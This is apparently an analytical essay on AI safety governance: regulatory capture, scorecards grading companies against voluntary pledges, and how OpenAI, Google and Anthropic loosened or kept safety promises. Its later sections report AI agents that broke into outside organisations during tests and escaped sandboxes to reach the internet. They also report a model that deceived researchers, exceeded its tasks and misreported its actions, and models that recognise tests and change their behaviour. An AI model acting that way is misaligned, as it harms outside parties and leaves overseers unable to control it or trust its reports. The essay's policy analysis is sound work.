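Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state has a power to compel that no company has, and an industry can use it to get subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought that industries often prefer control over entry to cash subsidies, because they would have to share the cash with every new firm. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

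In his account, voters put up with this because each loses too little from any one rule to bother learning about it, whereas the industry has much at stake and can offer politicians votes and money. This is now commonly called regulatory capture, meaning that rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

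His evidence did not fully support his thesis. He predicted, for example, that larger and more urban occupations would obtain licensing laws earlier. When he tested this on eleven occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, though those that were had the sign he expected. A ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can bear the cost of American drug approval far better than small innovators can, and the costly bank safety rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

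*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. It fits Stigler's theory less neatly, because he expected well-organised opponents to delay or block a rule that hurt them, and AI legislation has many such opponents. For example, the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of consumer attorneys both opposed the original SB 813. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of others to qualify. Ball was a Fathom fellow when he published his own certification proposal. So auditors, rather than developers, may be the private interest behind an audit rule.

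Yandle's theory explains how a self-interested group can succeed where it might fail alone. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because they sell more when the bars are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act. In AI the two roles are harder to separate. KPBS's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported California's auditing bills. A company would support such bills if it feared a catastrophe or if it wanted its competitors to face audits, and one company can easily have both motives, so we can infer little about Anthropic's motives from its support.

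### What could protect new entrants

A law can exempt small companies, as California's framework requirement does. Stigler's data suggest that small firms can do well in politics. When the American government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. But a law that covers every model with a certain capability could come to include smaller companies. Ball expects the cost of any given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year, so if such a model costs $100 million to build today, a company with $10 million could fall under the law next year. He would rather regulate companies than models, and an exemption based on revenue would avoid this problem.

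Shared standards could even make entry cheaper. Large customers already know the incumbents, but a newcomer has to prove that its model is safe, perhaps to each customer separately. If ten customers each want a review that costs the newcomer $3 million, a single $20 million audit that all of them accept would save it $10 million. With only two customers, the audit would cost it $14 million more than separate reviews. SB 813 also requires the state to avoid duplicate compliance work where practicable, for example by accepting reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements.

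A safety measure can work even if a firm adopts it for selfish reasons. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the provider invests in safety because it wants to charge more. A measure can also harm a rival without harming competition. Scheffman and Higgins quote Krattenmaker and Salop's *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986), which holds that competition suffers only if the firm that harmed its rival can then raise its own price above the competitive level.

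### Telling entrenchment from economies of scale

Large AI developers would have an advantage even without safety pledges. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, which a big company can spread over more customers. A $20 million audit would add less than 7% to the cost of a $300 million model. Compliance costs are therefore unlikely to be what stops most companies from developing frontier models, and they probably matter more to companies that train smaller models or adapt existing ones. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) identifies customers' switching costs as another source of market power.

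The most informative evidence would be a difference between similar companies, only some of which face the safety measure. Economies of scale handicap two small developers of the same size and training budget about equally, so if the one whose customers demand an audit loses sales while the other keeps growing in a market where nobody asks for one, the audit is the more likely cause. The gap should also open after customers begin to demand audits. Switching costs mostly help suppliers keep existing customers, so if a newcomer also loses first-time buyers because it lacks a certificate, that points to the audit. Higher prices would also suggest that the audit excludes rivals, because economies of scale lower a large firm's costs and need not raise its prices, whereas a firm that profits from excluding rivals should be able to charge more than it otherwise could.

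Scheffman learned to check such facts as an economist at the FTC. The agency had accused the major oil companies of squeezing independent petrol sellers, and the companies' documents contained hints about shutting the independents out. But the independents were gaining market share, partly because the majors were selling them more petrol. Scheffman and Higgins add that growth alone would not refute the theory, since the independents might have grown faster without the squeeze. Likewise, if a small AI developer grew after an audit requirement took effect, its growth would reveal little about whether the requirement had held it back unless someone compared it with a similar developer that never faced one.

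## Studies that score companies against their promises

Most evidence on whether AI companies keep their safety promises comes from researchers who score what the companies publish against a checklist. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories this way, including Apple, which signed last, in July 2024.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

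The pledges don't specify what a company must do to fulfil them. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and wrote a criterion for each one. A company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it met the criterion and 0 if they didn't. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently made each of the 480 judgements (16 companies on 30 indicators), giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements.

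OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with four points, or 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%, although Wang and colleagues put it at 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Those figures include a zero for Palantir, a data-analysis company, but the paper's table of scores gives it all three points. Counting those points would raise the average to 23% and leave 10 companies at zero. It would also raise the overall average from 52.7% to 53.3%, which probably explains why the versions differ.

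Some high scores mean little. Companies did best on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them make no models that generate sound or images and got all four points by default. Apple's total score was also four points. Every company reported what its model can do, which also helps market the model. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

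The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. About half of the final scores were 1s, so two people guessing in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the pledges. The team had to settle 117 disputed scores, about seven per company, while each of the top four companies is only one point ahead of the next. The scoring is therefore reliable enough to separate OpenAI from Apple, but not from Anthropic.

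### What a zero means, and what a one means

One part of the pledge on weights was to limit access "to those whose job function requires it". The researchers looked for a public document showing that Anthropic restricts access to the weights of its leading model, then Claude 3.5. They found its Responsible Scaling Policy, which discusses tools for managing access as part of a security standard. But the policy doesn't specifically say that these tools restrict access to the weights, so the researchers gave Anthropic a 0.

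The 0 means only that Anthropic's public documents did not describe a restriction on which employees can copy its most valuable asset. It would be surprising if the company had no such restriction. In the paper's table, four of the 16 companies earned this point. The result would be the same if all 16 restricted access and only four said so, or if only four restricted access and all four said so, even though the risk of theft would be very different.

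Companies may also have good reasons for not disclosing more. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept both points but reply that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could probably say more without weakening their security.

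A score of 1 can also be misleading. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined those steps, because the pledge had no standard for weighing the two.

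Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, have a similar problem. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that the programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. All three later received a point from Wang and colleagues for including AI systems in their bounties. They may have widened their programmes by then, but a yes-or-no indicator would have given them the point even if they hadn't.

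Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. A company could then earn the point for publishing its safety evaluations honestly and in full, even though the results understate the danger.

### The other scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. This fourth edition of the index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about from F (0) to A+ (4.3). They could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the overall score is the average of the domain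 scores.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud followed with 0.88 and 0.87, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, so the institute didn't try to assess it, and this area, where Wang and colleagues found the least evidence, remains largely unmeasured.

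SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only companies' safety frameworks, using criteria for good risk management. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes 65 criteria, each scored from 0% (the framework doesn't mention the measure) to 100% (exemplary implementation). According to the Future of Life Institute, the July 2025 edition rated 12 companies on how they identify, analyse and treat risks and on who is responsible for them. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

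Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues based their method, is narrower and measures only what developers disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its use in society. A developer could in principle score well by fully disclosing reckless practices.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, and it is easy to check whether they did. Ten of the 16 original signatories had done so by March 2025, according to METR's list. Of the other six, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) still had none in June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found. The institute's reviewers nevertheless gave companies without a framework a little credit for having signed safety commitments, including Mistral and Z.ai, which had not kept the most visible part of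 theirs.

### Why the same company gets different marks

The top three companies have ranked in the same order since the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The table compares three editions of the index with the other two scorecards and includes the developers that appear in most of the five.

| Developer | Wang and colleagues, White House pledges, evidence to December 2024 | SaferAI, safety frameworks, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
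|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | had not signed | 18% | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places on every scorecard, but the percentages are not comparable across scorecards. OpenAI scored 83% with Wang and colleagues, who used a minimum standard, and 33% with SaferAI, which measured the distance from an ideal. A company that does a little of everything it promised will score well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

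Rankings also depend on what each study covers. In July 2025 SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute ranked Google third and Meta fifth. SaferAI grades a company's written framework, but the institute also considers how models perform on safety benchmarks, how a company treats whistleblowers and what research it supports. A company's conduct can differ from its written policies. In 2026 the institute's reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company.

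The widest disagreement is over Microsoft. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman maintained until 2025, gave Microsoft 0% and OpenAI 32% for sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Wang and colleagues, whose information-sharing indicators were worth four points in total, gave Microsoft 75% and OpenAI 100%. They gave one point for belonging to a consortium run by the American government's AI safety institute, and another for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Membership gives a company a way to share information but doesn't show that it has shared any.

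Rubrics also reflect views about what a responsible company should do. The Future of Life Institute scores companies partly on whether they answered its survey and whether they endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Someone who thinks such a ban would be a mistake has no reason to regard a company's failure to endorse it as a sign of poor safety.

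Mistral, which develops open-weight models, says that the index does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection has some force, because one indicator covers whether a developer stops users from disabling safeguards through further training, which is much harder when users have the weights. But Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models also fared worst on a tracker of how leading models behave when they act as autonomous agents. This suggests that company documents do not fully explain open models' poor scores on the index.

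Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 that December, then fell to 0.47 in 2026. The company had no published framework in either of the last two editions. Such swings are likely when experts have little evidence and must decide how to score what is missing. In 2026 xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time, and this may have contributed to its lower score. But reviewers also cited reports that its chatbot had generated sexual images of minors.

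A company's grade can even rise after it weakens a promise. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework went from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although in between it had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a weaker one that depends on competitors. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Companies also earn credit in this domain for detailed definitions, thresholds and outside reviews, and reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the best in those respects. Because the grade averages such features, it doesn't show whether a framework still has the one clause that would stop a dangerous model.

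Nobody has shown that these scores predict harm. In the index's July 2026 edition, OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment because it tested for a wide range of dangers and worked with many outside testers. That same month, its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so the high score evidently did not mean that the company could keep its tests contained. One incident does not discredit the index, though, and developers of the most capable models have more ways to cause harm than others do.

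### Why members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest

The six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

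Part of this gap comes from the rubric itself. Two of the 30 indicators measure whether a company shares non-public information with other companies and whether it belongs to a forum that circulates information on risks. Amazon and Anthropic earned both points just by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Without these two indicators, the forum's members still average 73% and the other companies 42%, so the gap narrows by only about three percentage points.

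The rubric also treats companies unevenly when a promise doesn't apply to them. A company with no image or audio models got full marks on watermarking, but a company that hardly develops models at all could get zeros for not securing its weights. When those seven indicators are also left out, members score 71% and the rest 38%. That gap is nearly the same as the original, so the finding doesn't depend on the most questionable parts of the rubric.

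Wealth doesn't fully explain the scores either. Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are all very large companies, but they scored between 13% and 53%, while the much smaller Anthropic scored 80%. Wealth does help with some indicators. Amazon earned a point for free AI courses meant to reach two million people, whereas Anthropic's courses on using its own model didn't count because it hadn't aimed them at students or workers. But most indicators concern testing a model and describing the results. Frontier developers have more reason to do this than companies for which AI is one feature among many, and they are more likely to employ people who write up such results.

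The members may also be more committed to safety, or the forum may have helped them, since it has published technical reports intended partly to make voluntary commitments easier to meet. A single round of scores cannot separate these explanations, because companies that already had good practices or documentation may have been more likely to join. It would help to score Amazon and Meta before and after May 2024, when they joined. If they improved more than non-members over the same period, membership would explain the scores better than the kind of company that joins.

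If customers or legislators used a similar rubric to judge whether a developer is responsible, the forum's members would start more than 30 points ahead of their competitors, even if that lead reflected only better paperwork.

### What would show that a pledge worked

None of these studies shows that a pledge caused a practice, because none compares what signatories did with what they would have done without pledging. Wang and colleagues searched for anything the companies had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began in February could count towards a promise made in July. Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, where companies committed to having one.

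Companies also choose whether to sign, and they can most easily promise what they already do. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

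A proper baseline would require scores on the same indicators from before the pledge, both for signatories and for similar companies that did not sign. Suppose signatories rose from 45% to 69% over 18 months and the others rose from 30% to 44%. The signatories gained 24 points, but the others gained 14 without signing, so the pledge might account for the remaining 10. Attributing those 10 points to the pledge assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace without it, and that it put no pressure on companies that did not sign.

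Suitable comparison companies are hard to find. Apple could serve as one for the year before it signed the commitments, but it had little comparable AI to test or report on until it launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, late in that year.

Comparing practices within the same company would avoid this problem. For example, the White House pledge covered bug bounties but not whistleblowing policies. If signatories introduced bounties soon after July 2023 but left their whistleblowing policies unchanged, a general rise in concern for safety or a bigger documentation budget would be a less likely cause. The comparison would need several such pairs, because a company may want bounties for commercial reasons. It would also need old versions of company documents, and Wang and colleagues found that companies often take their documents down or make them hard to find on their websites.

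The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Laws might therefore explain any improvement in scores since 2025. To credit a voluntary pledge, researchers would have to find improvement in things that companies had promised and no law was about to require.

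Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did to meet each part, so that outsiders can see whether anything changed. Companies could make this comparison much easier by also listing their existing practices on the day they sign.

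## What companies did when a promise became costly

A scorecard can show that a company has a rule about pausing, but not whether the company would follow it if a competitor were close behind. Between March 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had to choose between caution and speed. They loosened some promises, met one late, and several times held back a model when no promise clearly required it.

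### Rules that gave way to competition

In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" capability in areas such as hacking until its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The same revision added an exception for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

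The condition about overall risk gives OpenAI the most discretion. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a second one may add little to the total risk, so the condition becomes easier to meet the worse the rival behaves. OpenAI also makes all of these judgements itself. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Still, an exception with published conditions is better than a quiet breach, and OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 statements about its most dangerous model.

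In 2023, Google promised the White House a public report on each significant new model, and in Seoul it promised to be open about how it handled risk. In late March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's limitations and safety tests. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) called the missing card an apparent violation of both promises. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, anyone could use the model for free from 25 March, but Google said it did not have to publish a card yet because the release was "experimental".

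Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Fortune reported that an expert on AI governance called the six-page card's account of the safety tests "meager". Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that it would publish a fuller technical report when the model was generally available. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

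The White House text set no deadline for the reports, so Google could defend a three-month delay as easily as a three-week one. But a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, and calling the model "experimental" did not change their risk. A model card costs little compared with a training run, so if Google would not delay a launch to publish one, its promise had little influence on the decision.

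Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. What remains of the commitment is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

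Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, in a statement to Business Insider reported by Firstpost. The argument from competition is a serious one, because in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that is careful alone may lose to a less careful one. If Anthropic believes it is more careful than its rivals, it can argue that pausing alone would make the world less safe.

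Critics reply that Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. Anthropic had always said it would update the policy, so it arguably broke no rule by rewriting it. But people had relied on the promise to pause because it was supposed to hold even when pausing hurt the company. If Anthropic can revise the policy when that happens, the policy is closer to a forecast of its behaviour than to a commitment. Anthropic revised it three more times by the end of May 2026.

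Anthropic now publishes risk reports and a list of dated safety goals in place of the pause. One goal was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on its own comparison. The work may well have made its models harder to misuse, but it did not require Anthropic to delay anything, so it doesn't show what the company would give up to keep a promise.

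### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's leading models, took part, along with an unreleased model that the company has not named and has since deactivated. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into three organisations during evaluations.

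OpenAI had partly anticipated this kind of event. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a model able to get around sandboxes (sealed test environments) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. But the framework lists the abilities most relevant to an escape, such as acting for a long time without direction and undermining safeguards, as "research categories", which have no capability thresholds. It does suggest some responses, including an extra report on safeguards for models that are already dangerous in another way.

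The framework also requires safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level, above High, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. For hacking ability at the High level, it requires security controls, plus safeguards against misbehavior by the model when the company uses it internally on a large scale. It is not clear that a test counts as large-scale internal use. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a break-in at one company is far less severe than what the framework was written to prevent.

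OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools, and had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It later claimed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI already had the necessary protection but had not applied it to its own tests.

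OpenAI's framework, like Anthropic's original policy, sets out what the company must do once a test shows that a model is dangerous, but does much less to address the danger of running the test. Both companies have since moved to address that danger. OpenAI says its approach must extend beyond the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally.

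No framework brought the break-ins to light. Hugging Face noticed the one on its own systems. Anthropic found its own cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them nine days after OpenAI's admission, so OpenAI's trouble probably prompted the search. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and that Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. In August, Meta disclosed a case that had occurred during testing by an outside firm. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

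### Pauses and withheld models

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed its conduct as well as its paperwork, which slowed its work and required more computing power. It immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. By OpenAI's estimate, the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert.

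Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

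This was probably enough to comply, but the promise was weaker than it seems, because OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard and chose what the standard contained. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements and was going ahead, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its internal safety advisory group, though a board committee oversees their decisions.

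OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model broadly two days later. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, so customers bore some of the burden.

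OpenAI's own tests support the decision to some extent. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of simulated tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older model. Other safeguards would have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. The framework allowed release once OpenAI judged that the remaining risk was small enough, but OpenAI was eager to sell the product it was judging.

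In September, despite the summer's repairs, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

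This is the best evidence that a pause made anything safer, because it led to specific repairs. It also suggests that OpenAI had restarted its largest run in August with serious weaknesses unfixed. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found several weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

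On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. Jain cited a very high standard for safety and alignment rather than a particular clause of the framework. OpenAI gave no new launch date.

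On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

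Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try 14 days on its own. The difference roughly measures how much longer Anthropic thinks all companies should wait than it will wait alone.

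| Case | Promise or rule at the time | Pressure | What the company did | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exception, April 2025 | No release at High capability without sufficient safeguards | Rivals might release without them | Reserved the right to adjust its requirements | Text is public; OpenAI judges whether its conditions hold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Public report on each significant new model | Race to lead the benchmarks | Published a short model card 22 days after release | Anyone |
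| Anthropic's policy 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall behind capability | Competition and lack of regulation | Dropped the pledge to pause regardless of rivals | Anyone, by comparing versions |
| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Safeguards during development only at the Critical level | Hugging Face incident; Astra in development | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest run until 28 August | OpenAI's own account |
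| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Halt at Critical until standards exist; release only with sufficient safeguards | A flagship launch | Slowed development, then released with limited cyber features | Users can see the limits; the risk judgement is OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's autumn pause, 2026 | No threshold cited | A model reached the internet | Paused training for 11 days and repaired flaws | OpenAI's own account |
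| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An internal standard for safety and alignment | Launch planned for October | Shelved the model | Non-release is visible; the test results are OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of rivals | Rivals a few months away; new shareholders | Delayed training by at least six weeks | Amodei's own account |

### Why they held back

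If safety frameworks caused this restraint, companies should have acted when a model reached a threshold. OpenAI did so twice. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might be at the Critical level and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, which went beyond its requirements for other models. It then restricted the cyber features of a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had named the threshold in its framework 16 months earlier, which made it harder to treat Astra as an ordinary release. The two training pauses are harder to attribute to the frameworks, because both followed an escape. Anthropic's delay is the hardest to attribute to them, because the company had removed the pledge that might have required a delay.

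Fear of liability could explain most of what OpenAI did. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers can expect claims for damages whether or not it has signed a pledge, and OpenAI first stopped the work most likely to harm outsiders. Some of its duties are also now required by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, overlaps with its voluntary framework, so a step that looks voluntary may be partly legal compliance.

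Self-interest also explains much of what these companies did. Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve alignment and to better protect its model weights, which it already had commercial reasons to guard. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a poor product as well as a risky one, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

The influence of publicity is harder to separate from that of the pledge. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day trading began. A delay was a good answer to these critics. Amodei (2026) openly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety spreads through reputation, because recruits choose a company for its responsible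 practices and competitors then copy them. On that view, acting for publicity is how safety spreads, but it will only produce precautions that outsiders can see and like.

The share listing also raises doubt about whether Anthropic's delay was costly. Anthropic raised $81 billion and announced the delay 11 days later. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, adding roughly $90 billion to the value of a company worth around $1.3 trillion. Investors may have thought the delay lowered the risk of a ruinous accident or harsher regulation. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough against encryption had circulated over the weekend. But if shareholders did welcome the delay, it was not costly in the sense that matters here, and nobody knows what Anthropic would do if its shares fell by 7% instead. The listing cannot explain OpenAI's pauses,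 at least not directly.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its decision. The cases from 2026 fit either view. The frameworks seem to have somewhat influenced how OpenAI handled Astra, but accidents explain the timing of the longest list of changes better than any promise does.

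### The cases that never become public

These cases are a skewed sample because somebody had a reason to publicise each of them. Companies announce a pause because it reflects well on them, or because customers are already waiting for the model. A company that considered a pause and decided against it has no reason to tell anyone.

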